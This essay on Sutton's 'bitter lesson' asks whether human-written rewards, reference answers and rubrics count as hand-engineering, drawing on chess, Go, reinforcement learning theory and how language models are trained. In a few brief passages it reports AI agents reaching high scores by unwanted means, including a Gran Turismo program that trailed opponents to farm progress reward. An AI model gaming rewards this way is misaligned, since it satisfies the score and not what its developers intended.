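# Specifying objectives and specifying solutions: what the bitter lesson counts as hand-engineering

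## What the bitter lesson says and what it leaves out

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that improve as computation gets cheaper have in the long run beaten methods into which researchers wrote their own knowledge of the problem. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who works mainly on reinforcement learning (training a machine by trial, error and reward), named the claim in a blog post of just over a thousand words, dated 13 March 2019. He writes a good deal about knowledge of how to solve a problem, but almost nothing about how people tell a machine which problem to solve. That gap matters more now than in 2019, because developers train language models partly on stored answers and grading checklists, some of which experts write.

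*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases its argument on the exponential fall in the price of a unit of computation, a generalisation of Moore's law. Sutton thinks most researchers work as though the computation available to them will never increase. If that were true, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get a better system. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

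Sutton concedes that researchers could in principle pursue human knowledge and computation together, but he thinks the two conflict in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method so that it makes poorer use of extra computation. As a result, he repeatedly finds that researchers build in what they know, enjoy the work, and see the system improve at once, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from researchers who relied on computation instead. A chess programmer, for example, can write a rule about rooks and have a stronger program by the end of the week. Improving it again takes another human insight, whereas a program that works by looking further ahead improves with a faster chip.

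Sutton thinks two families of method, search and learning, seem to scale without limit in this way. In search, the computer tries out large numbers of possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and in learning, it adjusts itself from data or experience.

### Four histories

Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. In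 computer vision, early methods looked for features that researchers had designed, such as edges and generalised cylinders, but neural networks have since replaced them.

Chess supports this account less clearly. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested non-expert outsider, went back to a paper by three of the engineers behind Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, which supports Sutton, but it judged those positions with about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. If a rook was stuck behind a pawn of its own side and that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, one feature gave the rook about half the credit it would have had on an open file. The engineers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

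Nielsen considers Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a purely self-taught program would have lost badly to it in 1997. DeepMind's later program, AlphaZero, used no hand-engineered chess features. It started from the rules and taught itself the rest. The long-run trend therefore supported Sutton, but Nielsen fairly complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which gives little guidance to anyone choosing a method today.

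Sutton wants researchers to stop "building in how we think we think", which he says fails over time. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that people should not try to build in things such as simple accounts of space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He says they should build in only the "meta-methods" by which a machine can find such things for itself. He wants agents that can discover as humans do, "not which contain what we have discovered". The rook feature is a clear example of what he objects to, because somebody discovered something about rooks and put it into the machine.

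The line between hand-engineered and learned solutions is slightly blurred even in computer vision. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution, which passes the same small filter over every part of an image so that the network can recognise an object wherever it appears. People chose that design because they already knew that objects move about.

### The missing subject

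Sutton never mentions rewards, labels or the choice of task in the essay. He mentions "huge training sets" once, in the passage on speech, but doesn't say who supplies them. He also mentions that Go programs learned a value function, which estimates how good the outcome will be from a given position. Such an estimate makes sense only once someone has defined a good outcome. In Go the rules do this, and nobody thinks of the rules as something an AI researcher built in.

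The four histories are also weak evidence about what happens when human knowledge is used to specify the goal, because the rival camps in each history shared a goal and differed in how they pursued it. Both schools of chess programmers wanted to win, and both schools of speech researchers wanted to recognise speech correctly.

In *A Better Lesson*, a reply posted the week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that massive training sets only move the human work somewhere else. People encode what they want the system to learn in the labels, which he called "just as much building knowledge in" as designing a component by hand. Sutton's wording leaves unclear whether labels count. He describes the losing side in chess as people who wanted "methods based on human input" to win, and a label would seem to be human input. His phrase "how we think we think" is narrower, and a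 label on a photograph of a stop sign is hardly a theory of how anyone thinks. The lesson can be read narrowly, as an argument against only built-in ways of solving a problem, or broadly, as an argument against any human contribution that has to keep growing for the system to improve.

### Policy, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning makes the gap easier to see because it separates the goal from the behaviour. It is also Sutton's own field, and he co-wrote its standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with Barto. A learner acts, receives a number, and changes its behaviour to receive higher numbers in future, without being told which action was right.

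Suppose the learner is a language model and its task is to count the whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. It could test every number from 1 to 360. A quicker way is to break 360 into primes, 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent and multiply the results: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each situation. Here it is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the question and what it has written so far. Each token it produces is an action. The *environment* is the task, its rules, and what the learner can observe and do. Here that means the question, a length limit, and perhaps a calculator. The *reward function* scores what happened, and training is meant to maximise that score. A simple reward function gives 1 if the final answer is 24 and 0 otherwise.

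Training then works by comparison. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program asks of each attempt whether it did better or worse than the average. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a full public account of how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of language models, compute for attempt *i* out of *G* attempts

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

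where $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt. If three attempts out of eight end in 24, the average reward is 0.375. Each correct attempt scores +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score is zero and there is nothing to learn from, so the Olmo team drops such groups.

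An attempt that arrives at 24 earns the same reward whether it factored, tested every number, or made a lucky guess. But people still picked the question, stored the number 24, and decided that only the final answer would count.

### How developers train a language model

Reinforcement learning comes last and is a small part of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token of existing text. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, before some shorter stages on more specialised text. At this point the model has been trained on many passages about prime factors and divisors, but it has learned to continue documents, so it may well follow the question about 360 with another question, as in a worksheet. For the largest Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of this training on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, compared with about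 nine days for everything afterwards.

The next stage uses demonstrations, recorded examples of a person or a system doing the task, which the model learns to imitate token by token. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. A demonstration for 360 might factor the number, add one to each exponent, multiply the results and finish with 24. Imitation teaches the model the method as well as the answer, which the reward of 1 or 0 did not do. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on another openly described model, lists about 871,000 examples in the first round of this stage, from mathematics and code to the use of search tools. The second round added around 30,000 expert-level worked examples in chemistry, along with synthetic arithmetic.

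Many developers then show the model pairs of answers and train it to prefer the better one. The Olmo team took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the model for answers that people prefer.

The last stage is reinforcement learning against a more explicit standard. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) distinguishes this stage from the earlier ones by what judges the model's output. In preference tuning, the judge is a learned model, whereas here it can be an ordinary program. The Olmo team used roughly 100,000 prompts and several kinds of judge to assign rewards.

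Some are plain checkers. If the prompt asks for a program that counts the divisors of any number, a checker can run the program on test cases (360 should give 24, and 7 should give 2). The team tried setting the reward to the share of tests passed, and also giving a reward only when every test passed. For prompts with constraints, such as a limit on the number of sentences, small functions check whether the answer meets all of them.

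Other rewards compare the model's answer with a *reference answer*, a stored answer like the 24 above. For mathematics, a program can tidy up the notation and compare the two. Where a correct answer could be worded in many ways, the team gives both answers to a *judge model*, another language model, which returns a score between 0 and 1. One source of these questions is a set of college-level examination questions with answers written by domain experts. Judge models can also help where a program might seem enough. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that, on science and engineering questions, model-based checking beat a standard rule-based matcher by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps, although the comparison used an internal model.

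Some prompts have no single correct answer to store. Two good explanations of why 360 has 24 divisors, both written for a ten-year-old, may share hardly a sentence. Developers increasingly score responses to such prompts with *rubrics*, which *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as checklists of weighted criteria for each prompt and describes as becoming the default for open-ended work such as clinical advice and scientific writing. A judge model assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. The result depends heavily on the judge. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the judge of research reports could find a criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle verdict often didn't match what experts preferred, so the developers reduced the three verdicts to two.

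A rubric for the ten-year-old's explanation might include the criteria "states that there are 24 divisors" and "breaks 360 into its prime factors". Both look ordinary, but a response that lists the divisors in pairs (1 and 360, 2 and 180, and so on) would meet the first and fail the second, no matter how well the child understood it.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes in passing that, even for mathematics and code, being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. Someone still has to choose, and Sutton's essay gives no rule for classifying that choice. It is unclear whether his objection to built-in knowledge covers objectives, meaning statements of what counts as success, or only built-in ways of achieving it. It is also unclear how to classify reference answers and expert rubrics, since a reference answer of 24 leaves the method open but a rubric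 line about prime factors does not.

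## How to tell an objective from a solution

Sutton's essay gives no rule for separating goals from methods, but his textbook with Barto does. The textbook starts from the reward hypothesis, which holds that people can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, over time. A robot learning to walk can earn reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot that collects empty soda cans can earn +1 for each can. In chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

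They then warn that the reward should specify what a program is to achieve, and not pass on what the designer already knows about how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even at the cost of the game.

A footnote in the textbook adds that knowledge of how to win at chess is better put in the learner's initial policy or initial value function (the starting estimate of how good each position is) than in the reward. So the textbook allows human knowledge of solutions outside the reward.

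"The Bitter Lesson", published the following year, is much harsher. Deep Blue's rook feature was part of how the machine evaluated positions, which is roughly where the footnote would put it, but the essay's objection still covers it. The textbook therefore helps to tell objectives from solutions, but putting a solution in the right part of the program doesn't exempt it from the bitter lesson.

### Method-neutral rewards

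A definition makes the textbook's rule more exact. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole course of action, meaning everything the learner did and everything that happened from start to finish. Let $o(\tau)$ be the result, such as a win, a loss or a draw, and let $G(\tau)$ be the total reward. The reward is *method-neutral* if, for every pair of courses of action,

$$o(\tau_1) = o(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; G(\tau_1) = G(\tau_2)$$

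The condition is that two courses of action with the same result always get the same score, so anyone who knew only the result could work out the score. In the example about the divisors of 360, the reward of 1 for ending in 24 meets this condition.

Signal bars on a phone give the same kind of information. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe a person who walks around looking for good reception. Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not which way to walk next.

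Whether a reward meets the definition depends on what people count as the result. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that loses 1 point for every time step it spends in a maze, so an escape after 30 steps scores −30 and an escape after 200 steps scores −200. This reward is method-neutral only if the result includes the time taken as well as the escape. Including the time seems right here. In one of the textbook's exercises, a designer gives +1 for escaping and 0 for everything else, then finds that the robot isn't getting any better at escaping. A very slow escape earns as much as a fast one, so the reward leaves out the speed that the designer wanted.

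The definition is useful only after somebody has decided what they care about. If someone counted every movement of the robot as part of the result, no two different courses of action would have the same result, and every reward would be method-neutral.

### A reward for copying an expert

It would be convenient if everything in the reward function were an objective and everything in the policy were a solution. Unfortunately, a reward function can contain a whole solution. Suppose a chess program earns 1 whenever it makes the move that a particular expert would make, and 0 otherwise:

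$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi_E(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a$ is the program's move, and $\pi_E(s)$ is the expert's move in that position. This is a legitimate reward function, but nobody can compute it without knowing what the expert would do in every position. It also ranks games badly. A program that copies the expert for 39 moves and then blunders into checkmate on the fortieth earns 39, while one that departs from the expert ten times in 40 moves and wins earns 30.

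Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a general version of this trick. For any policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, a reward of 0 for each of its choices and −1 for anything else makes that policy optimal. If expressing a task only meant making the desired policy optimal, they point out, a reward could express practically any task, and the question of which tasks rewards can express would be "rather trivial". So we can't tell whether someone's knowledge is an objective from the fact that they have written it as a reward.

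Barto and Dietterich also note that anyone can turn a task with labelled examples into a reinforcement learning task by giving more reward for smaller errors. They saw no reason to do this, since it makes the problem harder, but researchers have since found a use for something similar. *SQIL* (2019) describes an imitation method that gives a reward of +1 for matching the demonstrated action in a demonstrated situation and 0 for all other behaviour. The paper is a proof of concept that this method can be as effective as more complex methods that learn a reward first.

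The supervised fine-tuning of language models also fits this pattern. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y^*$, fine-tuning raises the log-probability that the model $\pi$ assigns to the demonstration. Reinforcement learning instead averages over the model's own attempts $y$ and weights each attempt by its reward, as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out. *GFT* (2026) shows that the two updates coincide if the reward is 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for everything else, with one correction:

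$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y \mid x)} \cdot \mathbb{I}[y = y^*] \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\mathbb{I}[y = y^*]$ is the reward. The fraction in front of it corrects for how rarely the model would produce the demonstration unaided. If a demonstration has 40 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one half, the model would write it all about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Dividing by that probability cancels out the rarity. *GFT* therefore describes fine-tuning as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

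The same reward expression can specify an objective or a solution, depending on how much of the response it compares with $y^*$. If $y$ is only the final number and $y^*$ is 24, any method that reaches 24 earns the reward. If $y$ is the whole response and $y^*$ is a full worked answer that uses prime factors, a response that correctly reaches 24 by listing the divisors in pairs earns nothing.

### Captures in chess

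Designers seldom write a reward that specifies only a solution. It is much easier to mix a hint about the solution into a sensible goal. Suppose a programmer gives a chess program +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adds 0.1 for each net point of material captured, on the usual scale where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

A program that sacrifices a rook and wins, finishing 5 points behind in material, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A program that captures every piece it can and gets checkmated while 16 points ahead scores −1 + 1.6 = 0.6. The loss scores higher than the win, so training will push the program towards the loss. A loss scores higher whenever the program's material balance is more than 20 points better in the losing game than in the winning one.

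A smaller bonus helps only partly. Each side's pieces, excluding the king, are worth 39 points in total, so at 0.02 per point every win outscores every loss (ignoring promoted pawns). But a program has to choose moves while the result is still uncertain. Suppose one plan wins 85% of the time, loses the rest, and leaves it 5 points behind on average. Another wins only 80% of the time but leaves it 15 points ahead on average. The first plan wins more often but has a lower expected score, 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 compared with 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. Intermediate rewards of one special form provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a bonus that the program keeps even when it loses does not have that form.

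Still, captures usually do help, and a learner that gets no reward until checkmate may learn very slowly. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton how a machine could cope with rewards as rare as the sale of a start-up after ten years. Sutton gave chess as an example. The reward is for winning, but the player also has a learned value function that predicts the long-term outcome. When the player takes a piece, the prediction goes up, and the increase immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture.

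If the prediction goes from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the move gets a learning signal of +0.2. In general the signal for a move is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the predicted outcome from a position and $r$ is the reward, which stays at 0 until the game ends. Adding up the signals over a whole game shows why this is safer than a bonus. Every prediction after the opening one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the total is the final reward minus the opening prediction. If the opening prediction is 0, the signals in a lost game add up to −1 and those in a won game to +1, regardless of material. In the game lost at 16 points ahead, the later falls in the prediction wipe out all the credit for the captures.

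The prediction also changes with experience, so a learner that keeps losing after greedy captures learns to predict losses from such positions. Sutton also told Patel that he greatly admired how AlphaZero would sacrifice material for a better position and wait a long time for the benefit, and a capture bonus would have penalised each of those sacrifices.

A programmer who wants to give the learner a head start can still do so. Sutton and Barto suggest writing the estimated value of a position as

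$$\hat{v}(s, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

where $v_0$ is the programmer's guess, $\mathbf{x}(s)$ is a list of features of the position, and $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights that start at zero. The guess could be 0.02 for each point of material. At first the learner relies on it entirely, and then experience adjusts the weights and corrects the estimate as far as the features allow. The textbook warns that this won't always speed up learning.

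In both cases, the programmer knows that captures usually help. Training can correct this knowledge if it is used as a guess about value, but putting it in the reward changes the program's objective, and no amount of computation will fix that. If anything, a stronger learner will find more ways to win material while losing the game.

### Limits on means

Some instructions about how to do a task are part of the objective. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and loses a little at each time step if its movement is jerky. Two runs that place ten objects each can therefore get different scores. The designer includes the penalty because they want movement that is both fast and smooth, not to help the robot place objects.

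Similarly, someone who asks for a proof wants valid steps, not just a correct statement that the theorem is true. Someone who asks an agent to raise a company's profits doesn't want it to break the law, even when that would be profitable. People want these limits on means (smoothness, validity and lawfulness) for their own sake, so under the definition above they are part of the result and belong to the objective.

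One way to tell a limit from a hint is to consider whether the designer would keep it after learning that it does nothing for the rest of the goal. A chess programmer who learned that captures had no effect on winning would delete the bonus for them. The owner of the robot arm might learn that jerky arms place just as many objects and still keep the penalty, because jerking wears out the motors or frightens the people working nearby. For a different designer, who penalised jerkiness only in the belief that smooth arms drop fewer things, the penalty would be a hint. The number in the code could be the same in both cases, because the difference lies in the designer's reason, which the code doesn't record.

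In 2026 AI agents reached high scores by means that nobody wanted, so leaving such limits out is not a harmless simplification. Writing them down as a reward is harder than it looks, though. Suppose the owner wants the arm to place as many objects as possible, provided that its average jerkiness stays at or below 5 on some scale:

| Policy | Objects placed | Average jerkiness | Owner's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
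| A | 10 | 5 | best |
| B | 8 | 1 | second |
| C | 30 | 6 | worst, because it breaks the limit |

A reward of one point per object minus a penalty of $k$ per unit of jerkiness can't produce this ranking for any value of $k$. Policy A beats B only if $k$ is less than 0.5, and it beats C only if $k$ is more than 20.

Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward that depends only on the current situation and action will rank all policies the way a limit on an expected total does. They want the whole ranking to be right because training in a complex environment often fails to find the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones. They also discuss the instruction that a machine should always be *able* to return to its starting point. Rewards of this kind typically can't express that either, because it concerns what the machine could have done as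 well as what it did.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of whole courses of action. Rewards can express many of these tasks, but each type includes some that no reward of the standard kind can express. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report a more recent proof that the reward hypothesis holds only for preferences that obey five axioms. One axiom requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes, which seems doubtful for values such as happiness and justice.

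An objective and a reward function are therefore different things. The reward for copying an expert contains a solution, and the limit on average jerkiness is an objective that generally can't be expressed as a single reward function. Whether the bitter lesson is an argument against a human contribution depends on what the contribution contains, not on which part of the software it is in.

### Two practical tests

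People can often judge how well a task was done even if they can't do it themselves. Barto and Dietterich give the examples of master-level chess and the efficient, fail-safe control of a national power grid, which few or no people can perform but people can score. A spectator who couldn't find one good move can still see who won, and a city's residents can count the blackouts without knowing how to balance supply and demand.

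One test is whether the designer could have written the contribution without knowing a solution. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can write the reward for winning. The penalty for jerkiness requires a measurement of the arm's motion, but no plan for moving it. A reward for copying an expert fails this test because somebody has to supply the expert's moves.

The test has a weakness. A beginner who has never won a game of chess can still suggest taking pieces, and that suggestion is still a hint about how to win, even if it's a poor one. So it helps to also ask whether a better solution that the designer hadn't foreseen would score higher. The capture bonus fails this second test, because a game won through an unforeseen sacrifice can score lower than a loss.

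Specifying the solution can keep a program from finding a better one. Barto and Dietterich report that human backgammon experts changed how they played certain positions after studying the policy that the program TD-Gammon had learned through reinforcement learning. A reward for winning rewards such discoveries, but if TD-Gammon had been rewarded for copying the experts of the day, every one of those improvements would have counted as a mistake.

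A solution may also not cover a situation that its author never met. Barto and Dietterich describe a car that learns to steer by copying an expert driver. The expert never lets the wheels leave the road, so the car has no examples of what to do when that happens. Even if the car steers correctly in 99.99% of the situations the expert meets, a single mistake can take it off the road, where it may crash. A large negative reward for crashing still applies off the road, and the car can learn from it to keep away from the edge.

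The two tests can disagree about a reference answer. A person or a program must find 24 before anyone can store it as the answer to the question about 360, so the stored answer depends on knowing a solution, or at least its result. But a model that reaches 24 by a method its trainers had never thought of still gets full marks, and it will get them more often if that method is more reliable than theirs.

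## Whether the lesson condemns only built-in solutions

Sorting human contributions into objectives and solutions matters here only if the bitter lesson treats the two differently. On the narrow reading it does. The argument for that reading has four steps:

1. The bitter lesson is an argument against building in knowledge of how to solve a problem.
2. A statement of what counts as success is not knowledge of how to solve a problem.
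3. When people choose rewards, tasks and training data, they are stating what counts as success.
4. Therefore the bitter lesson is no argument against human-set rewards, tasks and training data.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, which is the weak one. That step is easy to leave out because "rewards, tasks and data" sounds like another name for objectives.

### What Sutton was arguing against

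Sutton's wording mostly supports the claim that he was arguing against built-in solutions. Summing up the history, he says researchers have often tried to build knowledge "into their agents". In reinforcement learning the agent is the learner, and Sutton's own textbook treats the calculation of the reward as part of the agent's environment. So a rule about rooks is part of the agent, while a reward for winning is part of its environment. This is only a point about wording, though, since a reward for copying an expert is also outside the agent.

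Sutton's request that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us" is better evidence. Such a search needs a standard for what counts as good. Sutton wants people to stop doing the searching, but he doesn't ask them to stop choosing that standard. He also told Patel that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods", because they relied on general principles, and called methods that drew on human knowledge "strong". Both terms described ways of solving a problem, and both kinds of method need a goal.

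The four histories fit this too, since the winning systems all worked towards objectives that people had set, in the form of game rules, speech transcripts or labels on pictures. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, thinks these fields are unusual because their objectives are easy to quantify. He was responding to the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who had suggested that any organisation that can define quality and supply enough examples might get good results from AI agents without understanding its own processes. Breunig questions whether organisations can define quality, because most he has met find it very hard to define their objectives at all, and the numerical targets they do set tend to get gamed.

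The histories show that methods based on computation can win when humans set the objective, but these histories cover only fields where the objective was easy to state. They are not evidence about fields where stating the objective is most of the work.

Sutton's speech and vision examples are hard to reconcile with the view that he opposed every kind of human input. In both fields, the winning methods needed more transcripts and labels than the hand-designed ones they replaced. If he was warning against transcripts and labels, then half of his examples contradict his warning.

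### Deep Blue's evaluation function

Chess poses a different problem for the narrow reading. The machine that won in 1997 contained a great deal of knowledge about how to win, which its designers had deliberately built in.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chip at IBM, says in his slides on the project, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, that search speed alone might not be enough. The team's earlier machine, Deep Thought, played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches. In a serious match, human grandmasters learn from a computer's mistakes and then, in Hsu's words, "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". He therefore treated the chip's speed as secondary. The engineers aimed to include every evaluation term from the chess books and to create more terms for every known weakness of chess computers. They also planned connections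 to external programmable hardware so they could address new weaknesses as they appeared.

This knowledge slowed the chips somewhat. Each chip first made a quick estimate of a position in one clock cycle, using the largest terms. If that estimate didn't rule the position out, the chip ran a slower evaluation that took eleven more cycles, eight of them to scan the columns of the board. The 480 chips together still searched on a massive scale, but the team probably didn't think search was all that mattered, since it devoted so much of each chip to knowledge from chess books.

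The 1997 match is therefore weak evidence that built-in solutions lose. But the distinction between objectives and solutions is still clear, because Deep Blue's evaluation function estimated who would win, and the engineers could add or delete a term without changing what counted as winning.

A program that can't search to the end of the game, however, chooses the move that leads to the highest-rated position it can find, so its evaluation serves as its goal during play. If a term in the evaluation is wrong, the program will still use it to choose moves. Deep Blue relied little on learning, so it couldn't find such errors by losing games. Its engineers had to find them, and they had more work to do each time a grandmaster discovered one.

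The later history of chess programs is more favourable to the narrow reading. According to Breunig, Stockfish, a leading program, could search billions of positions in 2019 but still evaluated them by hand-written rules. Its developers borrowed the deep learning techniques of Leela, a program that had taught itself from the rules of chess, and trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's to evaluate positions. Stockfish then beat Leela. Breunig counts this against Sutton because the developers won with a smaller model. But they also dropped the hand-written evaluation rules and kept the rules of chess, as the narrow reading would predict.

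### Rewards and data that contain solutions

The next claim is that a statement of success isn't knowledge of how to solve the problem. Go is a fairly hard test of this claim. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in the workshop paper *The Reward Problem* (2024) that the reward used to train AlphaGo sounds trivial because it depends only on who wins. But Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the developers had to pick one. They chose the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer can score any game unambiguously.

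Someone needs to know a fair amount about Go to make that choice, but not how to play it well. Only the second kind of knowledge would help a player win, but Sutton's phrase "human knowledge of the domain" covers both, which is probably one reason people interpret him differently.

People who choose rewards, tasks and data do more than state what counts as success, as Mathewson's account of a racing program from Sony AI shows. The program played the driving game Gran Turismo. Its developers rewarded it for progress around the track and penalized it for going out of bounds, hitting a wall or losing traction. When an opponent was fast enough, the program learned to follow it, which earned plenty of progress reward without the risk of a collision. The developers then added a reward for overtaking.

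If the team had learned that the overtaking reward made no difference to who won, they would presumably have deleted it, so it was a hint about how to win. The penalty for losing traction looks like a hint too. But the team also wanted the program to respect racing's rules of sportsmanship, which was part of the objective. All of these went into one reward function, and nothing in the code distinguishes the hints from the objective.

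Training data are a harder case for the narrow reading because the text that large language models learn from is full of solutions, such as web pages that work through the divisors of 360 step by step. Sutton told Patel that these models are "in some ways" a classic case of the bitter lesson. He said that they do better the more human knowledge people put into them, which feels good, but that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

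A weaker version of the narrow reading can still hold. It exempts a human-set reward, task or dataset only to the extent that it specifies an objective. This version is harder to apply, because a reward function is not exempt just for being a reward function, and someone has to check each of its terms.

### The broad reading

The broad reading starts from Sutton's reason for the lesson, and not from his examples:

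1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and human work does not.
2. If every further improvement in a system needs more human work, then the supply of human work limits how fast the system can improve, however cheap computation becomes.
3. It makes no difference to this limit whether people spend the time on objectives or on solutions.
4. Therefore the bitter lesson is also an argument against human-written objectives, wherever a system needs more of them in order to improve.

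The first step is Sutton's own. A little arithmetic supports the second and third. Suppose that $n$ improvements to a system take

$$H(n) = F + hn$$

hours of human work, where $F$ is the work that people do once at the start and $h$ is the extra work for each improvement. If people can supply 10,000 hours a year and $h$ is 100, the system can improve at most 100 times a year, even if computation is free. If $h$ is zero, human work sets no limit after the start. The size of $F$ matters less and less, because the work per improvement is $F/n + h$, which gets closer to $h$ as the improvements add up. An hour spent on writing a reward counts for just as much here as an hour spent on a rule about rooks.

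The scoring rules of Go belong to $F$. Mathewson notes that AlphaGo and its successors used the same rules, so the later gains required no new definition of a win. Deep Blue's evaluation terms belong to $h$, at least if grandmasters keep finding flaws in them.

Brooks made the best-known version of the broad argument. Besides labels, he counted the design of convolutional networks, the choice of a network and training regime for each new problem, and the engineering of special chips that run trained networks on less power. He thought all of these use human intelligence, but in a different place and form. The better lesson, in his view, is to consider everything a solution requires, which so far had always included a lot of human ingenuity.

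Somebody who has to pay for a project should look at the total cost, but as a reply to Sutton, this mixes up $F$ and $h$. People worked out convolution once and developers have reused it in many vision systems, whereas a system may need new labels for each new kind of object it has to recognise. Brooks has a stronger argument when he says that most problems needed their own specially designed network, since people would then have to repeat the design work for each problem. That was a fair description of 2019, but it is less accurate now that developers use much the same network design for text, program code and images.

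A commenter on Brooks's post thought that Brooks and Sutton were both right, and said the trick was to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. An outcome reward does roughly this, but only for one task at a time, and Mathewson's worry starts from that limitation.

Mathewson also counts the human work, but he wants to get rid of it, whereas Brooks wanted to show that Sutton was wrong. Mathewson writes that "we must apply the bitter lesson to reward design". He borrows the phrase "the human brake" from Alan Turing, who wrote in 1945 that computing would speed up once people removed it. Mathewson thinks the brake in reinforcement learning is the person who programs a reward for each new task. This was tolerable in games and simulations, where researchers built the environment and could build a reward into it, but nobody programs the real world. He argues that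 if every new goal there needs a designer, reinforcement learning won't work outside the laboratory.

His examples show how much work such a designer might have. The OpenAI team that trained agents to play the video game Dota 2 rewarded a weighted combination of signals from the game, chosen by people who knew it well. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. The Sony team said it had spent a lot of time working out what to change to reach superhuman performance. Mathewson picked these two cases to make a point. They don't measure how the work grows with the number of tasks, and the paper has no experiment of its own.

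Even so, Mathewson expects rewards to keep coming from humans, because humans are the ones who judge whether behaviour is intelligent or meaningful. He mentions evolution as another possible source but suspects it would take a long time. He wants better ways to turn human judgements into rewards, such as training a model on a large set of people's preferences and letting it score new behaviour. In the terms above, that would make $h$ smaller but not zero, because people disagree, their preferences change, and someone has to keep asking them.

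Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading, on which approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches based on computation, from a "hard" one, on which scale is all anybody needs. The narrow and broad readings are both versions of the soft one, but they differ on what counts as relying on human knowledge. Rogers suggests that language models may be evidence against the lesson, because they work through the scale of human data as well as computation, and asks whose knowledge it is. On the narrow reading, the answer is slightly odd, because Sutton's complaint was about researchers who build in their own ideas of how thinking works, whereas the text on the internet comes from millions of people who weren't designing anything. On the broad reading, it doesn't matter who wrote the text. It cost developers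 little because other people had already written it, but there is a limited supply.

### What Sutton has said since 2019

Sutton has returned to the subject in two long interviews, and neither reading can claim all of what he said.

In the first, published on 26 September 2025, Patel asked what the reward function of a general learning agent would be. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton answered. He said that in chess it is to win, for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is to avoid pain and gain pleasure. He would also reward an increasing understanding of the environment. He probably meant that the method works with any reward, not that the choice is unimportant, since his textbook calls the design of the reward signal a critical part of any application.

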